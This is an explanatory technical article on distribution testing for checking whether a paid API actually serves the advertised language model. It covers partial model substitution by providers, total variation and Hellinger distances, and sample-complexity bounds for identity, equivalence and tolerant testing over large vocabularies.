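# Testing whether text came from a given language model, and how many samples it takes

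## What it means to ask whether text came from a given model

Many users of open-weight language models, whose parameters anyone can download, pay a hosting company for each request instead of running the models themselves. In 2026, a buyer who wants Qwen3.8-27B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, can choose among more than a dozen competing services on the marketplace OpenRouter. The buyer names a model and receives text, but nothing in the text shows which model wrote it. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes the resulting temptation for providers, who can answer a fraction ρ of requests with a cheaper model and still bill every one as a call to the advertised model. No single reply reveals this *partial substitution*. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that a provider may also make less obvious changes, such as storing the parameters at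 lower precision to cut costs (quantization), adding a statistical watermark to the text, training the model further, or getting the sampling settings wrong.

The buyer's question is a case of distribution testing, a field that overlaps statistics and theoretical computer science. A tester takes samples from an unknown source and decides whether the source follows a stated probability distribution or differs from it by at least a given amount, using as few samples as possible. The field applies to language models because a model with fixed settings is a probability distribution over pieces of text.

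### From next-token probabilities to whole texts

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called its *vocabulary*. *Key Concepts*, a page in Qwen's documentation, gives the example of " tokenization", which splits into " token" and "ization" (the space belongs to the first token). Qwen's vocabulary has 151,643 ordinary tokens, plus a few control tokens that do things like mark the end of a document. English text has three or four characters per token. Below, m is the vocabulary size and n is the length of an output in tokens.

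The model generates text one token at a time. It takes the text so far, including the prompt, and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A sampler then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next token.

Whoever runs the model can adjust the probabilities before the draw. The *temperature* T divides every score, so that token i, with score zᵢ, gets the probability

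exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly. *Top-k* truncation keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. *Top-p* truncation keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives an example with five candidate tokens at probabilities 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. Top-k with k = 3 drops the last two and leaves 0.556, 0.278 and 0.167. A temperature of 0.5, applied to the original five, is equivalent to squaring the probabilities and rescaling, which raises the top token from 0.50 to 0.734.

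These settings matter a good deal for testing. For Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, Qwen recommends a temperature of 0.6, top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 20, so at most 20 of about 150,000 tokens can appear at any step. K is the maximum number of tokens that can have non-zero probability at any step.

The step from single tokens to whole texts is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a text x₁x₂…xₙ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it, and of the probability that the model then stops:

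P(x₁x₂…xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁…xₙ₋₁) · P(end | x₁…xₙ).

A model ends a text by drawing an end-of-sequence token, which it can draw like any other token. *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* (2026) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings. Next-token probabilities can sum to 1 at every step and still fail to produce such a distribution, because the model may have some chance of never stopping. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) gives an example with two symbols, a and b, in which neither a nor the end symbol can follow b, so once b appears the model outputs b forever. Commercial services cap the length of a reply, which removes the problem.

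As a toy example, suppose a prompt asks about the weather and every reply has exactly two tokens, "very" or "quite" and then "warm" or "cold". The *reference model*, the one the buyer is paying for, starts with "very" with probability 0.7. The probability that "warm" comes next is 0.8 after "very" and 0.5 after "quite", so the model writes "very warm" with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. A cheaper substitute starts with "very" with probability 0.5, and the probability that "warm" comes next is 0.6 after "very" and 0.4 after "quite". The last column below shows the reference model when the provider sets the temperature to 0.5.

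| Reply | Reference model | Substitute | Reference model, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| very warm | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.795 |
| very cold | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.050 |
| quite warm | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.078 |
| quite cold | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.078 |

Real models differ from this one only in scale. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in *The Token Not Taken* that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token continuations. Every prompt also has its own table, so Gao and colleagues treat the prompt as part of the sample. The tester fixes a collection of prompts, draws one at random, collects a reply, and compares distributions over pairs of prompt and reply. The result applies only to the prompts in that collection.

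### Errors, and the distance between two sources

A statistical test compares a *null hypothesis*, here that the reference model wrote the text, with an *alternative*, that something else did. The *false-alarm rate* is the probability that the test flags a service that uses the reference model. The *power* is the probability that it flags a service that uses something else, so a test with a power of 0.7 misses three such services in ten. Judging a test requires both numbers, because a test that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero but also a power of zero.

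Suppose the buyer in the toy case sees one reply and knows that it came from either the reference model or the substitute. A sensible rule flags every reply that the substitute is more likely to write than the reference model is, which here means every reply except "very warm". This rule wrongly flags a reply from the reference model with probability 0.44 and misses one from the substitute with probability 0.30. These error probabilities sum to 0.74, and no other rule has a lower sum.

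That last claim is a theorem. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions P and Q is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability,

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

and it equals the largest gap in probability that the two distributions give to any event. In the table the differences between the reference model and the substitute are 0.26, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.15, so the TV is 0.26, which is also the gap on the single event "very warm". Canonne (2022), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, proves that for any test working from one sample, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate sum to at least 1 − TV, and that the rule just described reaches this limit. TV is therefore the best possible advantage in telling two sources apart from one sample. If a fair coin decides which of the two models answers, the best guesser is right with probability (1 + TV)/2, or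 63% here, against 50% for blind guessing. A TV of 0 means that the sources are identical, and a TV of 1 means that they never produce the same output. (Some papers drop the ½ and use the sum itself, so their distances are twice as large.)

Processing the samples cannot increase TV. If a buyer looks only at the first word of each reply, the comparison is between probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the distance falls from 0.26 to 0.20. Any test that reduces replies to a summary, such as their length or first word, can lose some of the difference in the same way. A good summary may still be worth using, because a tester can often learn more from a few hundred samples of a simple summary than from a few hundred full replies.

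One reply is weak evidence in the toy case, but 100 replies to the same prompt are enough to bring both error rates below 1%. The reference model produces "very warm" 56 times out of 100 on average, and the substitute produces it 30 times, so the buyer flags the service if the reply comes back 43 times or fewer.

Substitution is harder to detect when a provider uses the substitute for only a fraction ρ of requests. The TV distance between the resulting mixture and the reference model is exactly ρ times the distance between the substitute and the reference model. At ρ = 0.1, the TV distance in the toy case drops from 0.26 to 0.026. "Very warm" then appears about 53 times in 100, compared with 56 for an honest service, and chance alone moves that count by about 5 in either direction. However different the substitute is, a 10% mixture is at most 0.1 from the reference model.

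### Why "equal" needs "at least ε away"

So far the tester has known what the substitute is, which makes the job fairly easy because the tester can compute how probable the texts are under each model and compare. A buyer rarely knows this, since the provider could be using any of hundreds of models or a damaged copy of the right one. Distribution testing therefore takes the alternative to be every distribution that is far enough from the reference. In *A Survey on Distribution Testing*, Canonne (2020) describes this as a much more adversarial setting than the classical one, in which the statistician specifies two classes of distributions and builds a test to separate them. He calls researchers in his field pessimistic, but adds that the worst cases they worry about are often natural ones.

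The words "far enough" are needed because exact equality is impossible to test. *Lecture Notes for Testing Properties of Distributions* (Goldreich, 2016) gives a short counterexample, illustrated here with numbers. Suppose a source has 100 equally likely outcomes and a tester can draw 1,000 samples. A second source lowers the probability of 99 of the outcomes from 0.01 to 0.009995 and raises the last to 0.010495. The TV between the two is about 0.0005. A thousand independent samples can raise the distance to at most a thousand times that, a little under 0.5, so the tester's two error rates must sum to more than 0.5 and cannot both be below 25%. More samples do not solve the problem, because for a tester with a million samples there is another source, a thousand times closer, that is just as hard to distinguish. A provider who swaps models on one request in a billion is dishonest, but no affordable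 test will reliably detect it.

Testers therefore choose a distance ε and an allowed probability of error δ. The test must accept with probability at least 1 − δ when the source equals the reference, and reject with probability at least 1 − δ when the source is at least ε away in TV. If the source is different but closer than ε, either answer counts as correct. The *sample complexity* is the smallest number of samples N with which some test meets these requirements even in the worst case.

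Theorists usually put the same limit on both kinds of error, often a lenient 1/3, because repeating a test and taking the majority verdict reduces the error quickly. Statisticians more often fix the false-alarm rate first, typically at 5%, and then try to maximize power. Most experiments on language models follow the statisticians' convention. As a result, "the number of samples needed" in a theorem applies to every alternative at distance ε, while in an experiment it applies only to the few alternatives tested.

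### Identity, equivalence and tolerance

The problem depends on what the tester knows about the reference. In *identity testing*, which statisticians call goodness-of-fit testing, the reference is fully known and the source is unknown. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) poses this problem for language models, with a black-box model as the unknown source and a weighted automaton (a simple machine that assigns probabilities to strings) as the known reference. In *equivalence testing*, also called closeness or two-sample testing, both distributions are unknown and the tester has samples from each. Equivalence testing is at least as hard as identity testing, because a tester who knows the reference can generate samples from it and run an equivalence test.

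Someone who buys access to an open-weight model is close to the setting of identity testing, where the reference distribution is fully known. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. The tester runs the reference model on their own machine, where they can inspect its scores and draw as many samples as they like, while the suspect service returns one reply per call and charges for each. The reference distribution is "fully known" in the sense that the tester can compute the probability of any particular text, though they could never list the probabilities of all texts. Gao and colleagues treat the same audit as equivalence testing and use only samples from the reference model and the service. Someone checking a reseller of a closed model has to rely on samples from both sides, because the developer's official service also provides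 only samples.

Both definitions guarantee acceptance only for an exact match, which an honest service may not achieve. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the mix of requests a server handles together, or the low-level numerical routines it uses, can slightly shift a model's probabilities for the same prompt. *Tolerant testing* allows for such shifts. The tester picks two distances from the model, accepts any source within the smaller one, and rejects any source beyond the larger one. This is usually closer to what a buyer wants to know, but Canonne warns that it typically takes many more samples than ordinary testing.

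A harder problem appears in the last column of the table, where the provider serves the right model but at temperature 0.5. That alone puts its replies at a TV of 0.235 from the reference, while the dishonest substitute is at 0.26. A tolerance wide enough to accept the first would leave almost no margin for rejecting the second. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that both sides use the same decoding settings. TokenRhythm assumes that providers choose their own settings, mostly without documenting them. In support of this, the company found that even the model developer's own service penalizes tokens that have already appeared in the text.

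*API-TAIL* addresses this with a *composite null*, a null hypothesis that allows many legitimate distributions. The tester lists honest configurations (various temperatures, truncation rules, penalties and default instructions) and flags a service only if its replies fit none of them. This would work in the toy case, because lowering the temperature makes "very warm" more common while the substitute makes it rarer, so the two changes are easy to tell apart even though they are about equally large. Each configuration on the list reduces the test's power by giving a dishonest provider one more way to look honest, but leaving out a configuration that real providers use produces false alarms.

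The question can concern one text or many. Traditional authorship attribution tries to identify who wrote a single document, often from a list of candidates. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) instead tests whether most of a set of samples came from a given model or very few did, with the tester choosing the two percentages. Because this test allows for some samples from other sources, it suits a collection of computer code of mixed origin, but it would not flag a provider who substitutes another model on one request in twenty.

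Passing any of these tests is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, uses an equality test as a second line of evidence. It cautions that a pass does not certify that a service provides the model it claims, because the test covers only the samples it evaluated. The provider could still use a different model for other requests.

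### What the tester can see

How many samples these tests need depends heavily on the tester's access to the model. There are four main kinds of access.

- **Finished texts:** the tester sends prompts and reads complete replies, which theorists call sampling access.
- **Prefix queries:** the tester chooses the beginning of a text and receives one sampled next token.
- **Log-probabilities:** the tester can read the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to next tokens, and adding them along a text gives the log-probability of the whole, although services that offer this, as *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes, return them for only the top few tokens.
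- **Weights:** the tester holds the model's parameters and can run it at will, drawing any number of samples and computing the probability of any text.

The tester may have different access to the unknown source and the reference model. In Canonne, Pote and Sarkar's setting, the tester has a fixed set of texts from the unknown source, and can get both fresh samples and probabilities from the reference model. The buyer of Qwen3.8-27B has the reference model's weights, but gets only finished texts from the service and pays for each request. Local computation also costs money, but only the paid requests reveal anything about the service, so N is the number of those requests.

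## The number of samples needed to check a stated distribution

### When the substitute is known

Checking is cheapest when the buyer suspects one particular substitute and can compute how probable any reply is under both models. Let P be the reference model's distribution and Q the substitute's. The buyer collects N independent replies x₁, …, x_N and adds up their log-likelihood ratios:

L = log(P(x₁)/Q(x₁)) + … + log(P(x_N)/Q(x_N)).

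Replies that the reference model is more likely to write raise L, and the others lower it. The buyer flags the service if the final L is below a chosen threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, this likelihood-ratio test has the highest possible power for any false-alarm rate the buyer accepts, provided the threshold is set correctly. Sometimes the test also needs a random choice when L equals the threshold.

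How many replies this takes depends on how fast the evidence builds up, and TV is an awkward measure of that. The *Hellinger distance* H works better. Canonne, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *The Structure of Optimal Private Tests for Simple Hypotheses*, define its square as half the summed squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities:

H²(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ (√P(x) − √Q(x))² = 1 − Σₓ √(P(x)·Q(x)).

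The last sum measures how much the distributions overlap, from 0 when they share no outcome to 1 when they are identical. Under each distribution, the probability of N independent samples is the product of their individual probabilities, so the overlap between the two joint distributions is (1 − H²)^N. The best test's two error rates add up to the sum of min(P, Q) over all possible sets of N replies. The smaller of two numbers never exceeds the square root of their product, so this total is at most (1 − H²)^N, which is at most exp(−N·H²). The two error rates therefore sum to at most δ after log(1/δ)/H² samples.

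No test can do better than this by more than a constant factor when it must keep both kinds of error equally low. *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) gives a short proof of a more general version, in which the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of four, ignoring rounding.

The formula does not include the number of possible outcomes, so for a given H, the number of samples needed is the same whether P and Q are distributions over four replies or over every possible page of English. In the weather example, H² is 0.037, so 121 replies guarantee that the two error rates sum to at most 1%. Counting "very warm" did about as well with 100 replies, so the guarantee is slightly loose. If the provider substitutes on only one request in ten, H² falls almost a hundredfold and the same guarantee requires about 12,000 replies.

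TV alone does not determine the number of samples needed, since H² can lie anywhere between TV²/2 and TV. Two coins that land heads with probability 0.45 and 0.55 have a TV of 0.1, and so do a coin that never lands heads and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Telling the first pair apart, with error probabilities summing to 1%, takes about 660 tosses. The second pair takes 44, because a single head rules out the coin that never lands heads. Similarly, at the same TV, a substitute that sometimes writes things the reference model never writes is far easier to detect than one that only shifts the frequencies of ordinary replies.

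The formula is also less reliable when one kind of error matters much more than the other, as *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) shows with coins like the last pair. Suppose a substitute uses some telltale phrase in 10% of its replies and the reference model never does. A buyer who flags the service on seeing the phrase never raises a false alarm, and needs 22 replies to bring the miss rate below 10%. If instead only the reference model uses the phrase, in 10% of its replies, the buyer can flag a service only because the phrase is missing, and needs 132 replies to bring the false-alarm rate down to one in a million. H is the same in both cases. The paper gives a formula that is correct up to constant factors for every pair of error rates up to 1/8.

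### When the substitute could be anything

A buyer who doesn't suspect a particular source has no Q to put into the likelihood ratio, so the test must detect any source whose TV distance from the reference is at least ε. The number of samples needed now depends heavily on the number of possible outcomes, k. From here on, the running example uses k = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1.

The obvious plan is to learn the source's whole distribution by recording how often each outcome appears, and then compare it with the reference. Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, gives a quick way to bound the cost. If the recorded frequencies are more than ε away from the true probabilities in TV, then some set of outcomes has appeared too often by more than ε. For any one set, the chance of this is at most exp(−2ε²N), by a standard inequality for averages. There are 2^k sets, so the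 chance that any of them is off is at most 2^k · exp(−2ε²N), which is below δ once

N ≥ (k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2ε²).

In the running example this is about 35 million samples. To compare the result with the reference, a tester needs an estimate more accurate than ε, and an accuracy of ε/2 raises the number to 139 million. Up to a constant factor, learning takes k/ε² samples, or 100 million here, and no learning method needs fewer.

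Testing takes far fewer samples than learning the distribution, because it requires only a yes-or-no answer rather than estimates of a million probabilities. The table gives the number of samples needed for k = 1,000,000 at a fixed probability of error. It omits constant factors, so the figures are orders of magnitude.

| Task | Samples, up to constants | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell two known candidates apart (TV = ε) | 1/H² | 10 to 200 | 100 to 20,000 |
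| Identity testing | √k/ε² | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Equivalence testing | max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²) | 215,000 | 10 million |
| Tolerant testing (accept up to ε/2, reject from ε) | k/(ε² log k) | 7 million | 720 million |
| Learning the distribution | k/ε² | 100 million | 10 billion |

### Counting repeats

Identity testing is simplest when the reference is uniform, with probability 1/k for every outcome. The test counts *collisions*, which are pairs of samples with the same outcome. If the source gives outcome i the probability pᵢ, two samples collide with probability

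Σ pᵢ² = 1/k + Σ (pᵢ − 1/k)².

The second term, Σ(pᵢ − 1/k)², is zero only for the uniform distribution, which therefore has the lowest collision probability of any distribution on k outcomes. If the source is at least ε from uniform in TV distance, the absolute differences |pᵢ − 1/k| sum to at least 2ε. By Cauchy–Schwarz, their squares sum to at least 4ε²/k, so the collision probability is at least (1 + 4ε²)/k.

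N samples form about N²/2 pairs, so a uniform source produces N²/(2k) collisions on average. A source that is ε-far from uniform produces at least 2ε²N²/k more on average. Under the uniform distribution, the variance of the count is almost equal to its mean, so the standard deviation is about N/√(2k). The extra collisions stand out once they exceed a few standard deviations, which requires N to be of order √k/ε².

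In the running example, 100,000 samples form about 5 billion pairs. A uniform source produces about 5,000 collisions, with a standard deviation of about 71, and a source at a distance of 0.1 from uniform produces at least 5,200 on average. A tester who sets the threshold at 5,100 wrongly rejects a uniform source about 8% of the time, and misses a source at distance 0.1 about as often. Most outcomes have not appeared even once in these samples, so the tester has learned almost nothing about any individual probability.

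The variance for a source that is far from uniform takes more work. A heavy outcome makes collisions arrive in clumps, because three samples with the same outcome count as three collisions. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016), in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness*, bound the variance by

N²·Σpᵢ² + N³·(Σpᵢ³ − (Σpᵢ²)²).

Dropping the subtracted square makes the bound on the number of samples too high. Goldreich and Ron introduced the collision test in 2000 as a way to check that a network is well connected. In such a network, a short random walk ends at an almost uniformly random point. Their analysis gave √k/ε⁴ samples, or 10 million in the running example. In 2008, Liam Paninski reached √k/ε² with a slightly different test, which counts the outcomes that appear exactly once, though his proof did not cover very small ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues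 then showed that the original collision test also needs only √k/ε² samples.

The constants in proven bounds are much larger than tests actually need. The theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues guarantees a 75% chance of the right answer in each case with 800√k/ε² samples when ε is a TV distance. That is 80 million samples here, barely fewer than learning the distribution would take, although the calculation above shows that 100,000 are enough. The √k in such a theorem describes how the number of samples grows with k, but simulating the test is a better way to find the number itself.

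### Why no test needs fewer

No uniformity test can work with far fewer than √k samples. Suppose a source uses only half of the outcomes, chosen at random, and gives each of them twice its uniform probability. Its TV from uniform is ½. But until an outcome repeats, its samples are indistinguishable from uniform ones, because both are lists of different outcomes in random order. By the birthday paradox, repeats become likely only after roughly √k samples, or 1,000 in the running example.

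Paninski's lower bound adds the factor of 1/ε² by using a source that is harder to tell from uniform. The k outcomes are split into k/2 pairs. In each pair, a fair coin toss decides which outcome gets probability (1 + 2ε)/k and which gets (1 − 2ε)/k. Every such source is exactly ε from uniform. The tester may know the pairs, but not the results of the tosses.

Only couples that turn up more than once give this tester evidence, since either member of a couple was equally likely to be the favored one. When two samples fall in the same couple, they are the same outcome with probability ½ under the uniform distribution and ½ + 2ε² under the altered source, or 50% against 52% at ε = 0.1. Each such pair of samples is like one toss of a coin that may be slightly biased. Detecting a bias of 2ε² takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ tosses, and N samples provide about N²/k of them, so N must be at least of order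 √k/ε².

With 10,000 samples in the running example, the tester gets about 100 such tosses, far too few to tell 50% from 52%. A formal proof compares N samples from the uniform distribution with N samples from an altered source whose coins are random. Canonne's survey outlines how this is done. With all the constants written out, the TV between the two sets of samples is at most

½·√(exp(16N²ε⁴/k) − 1),

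which is 0.21 for N = 10,000. The two error rates of any test whatsoever then sum to at least 0.79, hardly better than guessing. With 100,000 samples the tester gets 10,000 tosses, and a bias of two percentage points is easy to see.

Requiring higher reliability raises these numbers only modestly. Repeating a test and taking the majority verdict multiplies the number of samples by about log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of error. Better tests need on the order of (√(k·log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε² samples. Reducing the probability of error to one in a million takes about four times as many samples with a better test, compared with about fourteen times as many with simple repetition.

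### From the uniform distribution to any known reference

Real references are rarely uniform. In 2001 Batu and colleagues gave the first general identity test, which groups outcomes with nearly equal probability under the reference into buckets. It then checks that the source is close to uniform within each bucket and that each bucket gets the right share of the samples. At a fixed ε, the test needs at most on the order of √k samples for any reference, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound also contains a factor of 1/ε⁶, which brings it to more than 10 billion samples in the running example, a hundred times the number needed to learn the whole distribution.

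Later tests avoid buckets by adapting Pearson's chi-squared test, one of the oldest goodness-of-fit tests in statistics. Let qᵢ be the reference probability of outcome i and Xᵢ the number of times it appears in N samples. A typical statistic is

T = Σᵢ [(Xᵢ − N·qᵢ)² − Xᵢ] / (N·qᵢ).

Pearson's original statistic does not subtract Xᵢ. If the source matches the reference, chance alone makes the squared difference about Xᵢ on average, so subtracting Xᵢ leaves an average near zero. The subtraction also removes much of the noise from rare outcomes. In the running example with a uniform reference and 100,000 samples, the expected count of each outcome is 0.1. Each outcome then adds about 12 to the variance of Pearson's statistic but only about 2 to the variance of T.

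On average, T is about N times the *chi-squared divergence* Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)²/qᵢ, which is at least 4ε² for a source that is ε-far in TV. For an honest source, the standard deviation of T is about √(2k). As before, 4Nε² exceeds this once N is on the order of √k/ε², but the result now holds for any reference. Proofs treat outcomes with extremely small qᵢ separately, because dividing by qᵢ would let one stray sample dominate the sum. When the reference is uniform, T is the collision count, shifted and rescaled.

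*The uniform distribution is complete with respect to testing identity* (Goldreich, 2019) converts the samples instead of the test. In the weather example, the reference probabilities of the four replies are 0.56, 0.14, 0.15 and 0.15, all multiples of 1/100. The tester prepares 100 numbered tickets and assigns 56 of them to "very warm", 14 to "very cold" and 15 to each of the others. For each reply that arrives, the tester draws one of that reply's tickets at random. Tickets from the reference model are exactly uniform over the 100 numbers, and tickets from the substitute are at a TV of 0.26 from uniform, the same as the TV between the two models' replies. The tester can then run any uniformity test on the tickets.

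Most references do not have such convenient probabilities, so Goldreich rounds them. The tester first replaces half of the samples, chosen at random, with uniformly random outcomes. This halves all distances but ensures that every outcome has probability at least 1/(2k). The tester then discards up to a third of the samples of each outcome, so that the remaining probabilities are multiples of 1/(6k). Discarded samples count as one extra outcome. Testing identity to any reference on k outcomes at distance ε thus becomes testing uniformity on 6k outcomes at distance ε/3. The conversion is appealingly simple, but it raises the √k/ε² figure by a factor of 22, to 2.2 million in the running example. It also proves that the uniform distribution is the hardest reference to check, up to a constant factor.

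### References that are easier to check

If the uniform distribution is the hardest case, other references should need fewer samples. At the extreme, testing against a reference that always produces the same outcome takes only about 1/ε samples, since any other outcome proves a difference. Valiant and Valiant, in *An Automatic Inequality Prover and Instance Optimal Identity Testing*, worked out how the number of samples depends on the reference. Their test is *instance-optimal*, meaning that even a test designed for that one reference could use fewer samples by at most a constant factor.

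The bound depends on the *2/3-norm* of the reference,

‖q‖₂⸝₃ = (Σᵢ qᵢ^(2/3))^(3/2),

a measure of how widely the probability is spread. The tester first deletes the single most likely outcome, and then the least likely outcomes up to a total probability of ε/16. The number of samples is of order

max(‖q'‖₂⸝₃ / ε², 1/ε),

where q' is what remains of q. An earlier version of the work, *Instance-by-instance optimal identity testing*, notes that the 2/3-norm of a distribution with k outcomes is at most √k, which gives back √k/ε². The uniform distribution reaches that maximum. The number of heads in k fair coin tosses, which clusters around k/2, has a norm of order k^(1/4), and so costs k^(1/4)/ε². For some references the proven upper and lower bounds do not quite meet, because they delete tails of different sizes.

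A concentrated reference distribution can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose that 100 of the million outcomes share 99.5% of the probability equally and the other 999,900 share the remaining 0.5%. At ε = 0.1 the tester may ignore up to 0.625% of the probability, which covers the whole tail. The 2/3-norm of the rest is about 10, and the number of samples falls from 100,000 to about 1,000. If the tail holds 5% of the probability instead, the tester must keep most of it, and the number rises to about 6,600. The number of samples depends on how many outcomes carry probability that matters at the chosen ε, and hardly at all on how many are possible. For one next token from Qwen3 at its recommended settings, at most 20 outcomes are possible and the bound is no more than about 450 samples. That bound does not apply to whole texts, whose probability is spread over vastly more outcomes.

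### When both sources are unknown

Batu and colleagues began the study of equivalence testing in 2000. Work over the next fourteen years established that the optimal number of samples from each source is max(k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε²). The first term is larger whenever k exceeds 1/ε⁴. That threshold is only 10,000 in the running example, so the tester needs about 215,000 samples from each source, a little over twice as many as identity testing needs.

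The tester needs more samples because it no longer knows which outcomes are supposed to be common. Suppose both sources put half of their probability on the same 10,000 heavy outcomes. Each source spreads its other half over nearly 500,000 light outcomes, and the two light sets do not overlap. The TV between the sources is then ½. A tester who knew one of the distributions would detect the difference within a few samples, because half of what the other source produces is impossible under the known distribution.

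A tester who has only samples must look for outcomes that appear in both sets. With 1,000 samples from each source, there are about 25 such matches, all of them heavy outcomes. If the two sources had the same light outcomes, these would have added half a match on average, which is too small to detect against the random variation in the other 25. To do better, the tester must identify the heavy outcomes, which takes on the order of k^(2/3) samples. The first equivalence tests did this explicitly, comparing outcomes with probability above k^(−2/3) one by one and running a collision-style test on the rest.

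The optimal test by Chan, Diakonikolas, Valiant and Valiant handles everything with one sum, as Canonne describes. If outcome i appears Xᵢ times in samples from one source and Yᵢ times in samples from the other, the tester computes

Z = Σᵢ [(Xᵢ − Yᵢ)² − (Xᵢ + Yᵢ)] / (Xᵢ + Yᵢ)

over the outcomes that appeared at least once, and reports a difference if Z is too large. The total count Xᵢ + Yᵢ takes the place of the unknown reference probability. The algorithm is simple, and most of the difficulty of the proof is in bounding the variance of Z.

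### Why tolerance is expensive

A tolerant test accepts any source within ε₁ of the reference and rejects any source beyond ε₂. Gregory and Paul Valiant showed that when ε₁ is half of ε₂ and both are constants, such a test needs on the order of k/log k samples. Estimating the distance itself to within a small constant takes the same order of samples. This is only a factor of about log k fewer than learning the distribution requires, which for constant ε is proportional to k.

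Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, filled in the range between no tolerance and a lot of it. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of samples is

√k/ε₂² + (k/log k) · max(ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²).

The number of extra samples that tolerance requires depends on ε₁/ε₂². This is surprising, since ε₁/ε₂ seems the natural measure of how hard the two cases are to separate. In the running example, with ε₂ = 0.1, a tolerance of up to about 0.001 adds few samples by comparison, because the second term stays below the first. A tolerance of 0.01 requires between 70,000 and a million extra samples, depending on the unresolved logarithm, and a tolerance of 0.05 requires millions.

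One reason is that collisions are a poor measure of TV. If 1% of a uniform source's probability is shifted onto a single outcome, 100,000 samples produce about 505,000 collisions, although the source is only 0.01 from uniform. A source 0.1 from uniform, with the difference spread over all outcomes, produces only 5,200. An ordinary identity test can safely treat any excess of collisions as evidence of dishonesty, since an exact match produces no excess. A tolerant tester has to measure how much probability has moved, which it cannot determine from the collision count.

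A better statistic can deal with one heavy outcome. Canonne, Jain and colleagues scale down the contribution of outcomes where the two distributions visibly differ, so that a few large differences don't dominate the total. The absolute value in the definition of TV is a deeper obstacle. With fewer than about k/log k samples, almost every outcome appears only a handful of times. A tester can then use the counts of outcomes seen once, twice, three times and so on to estimate averages of pᵢ², pᵢ³ and other low powers, but little else. These averages are enough to estimate any low-degree polynomial in the differences, including the sum of their squares. But low-degree polynomials approximate |x| badly near zero, where it has a sharp corner and where most of the differences lie.

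The proof of the lower bound uses this to construct two families of sources, one within ε₁ of uniform and the other more than ε₂ away, such that the low powers of their probabilities have the same averages. The two families produce nearly identical patterns of repeats until the number of samples approaches k/log k. Without tolerance, the corner doesn't matter, because the sum of squared differences is zero exactly when the distributions are equal.

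Some kinds of tolerance, however, add little to the number of samples needed. With only two candidates, *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (Suresh, 2020) gives a test that still works when the source is merely close to one of them in Hellinger distance. It needs no more samples than the likelihood-ratio test, up to constant factors. For identity testing, the number of extra samples depends on which distance defines the tolerance. *Which Distribution Distances are Sublinearly Testable?* (Daskalakis, Kamath and Wright, 2017) shows that √k/ε² samples are still enough to accept every source with a chi-squared divergence of up to ε²/4 from the reference and reject every source ε-far in TV. At ε = 0.1, the accepted sources include any whose probabilities are all within 5% of the reference values, such as 0.0105 where the reference has 0.0100.

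Small numerical differences between servers could fit that description if they shift every probability by a small percentage. A change that makes rare outcomes much more common does not fit, because dividing by their small reference probabilities makes the chi-squared divergence very large. Daskalakis and colleagues also considered the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ pᵢ·log(pᵢ/qᵢ), which increases less under such changes. Tolerating the same amount of Kullback–Leibler divergence raises the required number of samples to k/log k. Equivalence testing requires that many samples even when the tolerance is in chi-squared divergence.

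This test also needs fewer samples when the reference puts most of its probability on a few outcomes. Canonne, Jain and colleagues derive a version of their bound for a particular reference, which replaces k with measures of how many outcomes carry most of the probability. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 4,000 samples to accept every distribution within 0.05 of the reference with 99.5% of its probability on 100 outcomes and reject every distribution beyond 0.1, compared with millions for a uniform reference on the same million outcomes.

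## The effect of large vocabularies and long outputs

Identity testing takes on the order of √k/ε² samples, which is manageable for a million outcomes. But a vocabulary of m tokens allows k = mⁿ different texts of n tokens, so for text the formula becomes

N ≈ m^(n/2) / ε².

Each extra output token multiplies N by √m. The table gives N at ε = 0.1 for Qwen's vocabulary of 151,643 ordinary tokens and for the K = 20 tokens that its recommended settings allow at each step.

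| Output length | All 151,643 tokens possible | 20 tokens possible at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 39,000 | 450 |
| 2 tokens | 15 million | 2,000 |
| 5 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 180,000 |
| 10 tokens | 10²⁸ | 320 million |
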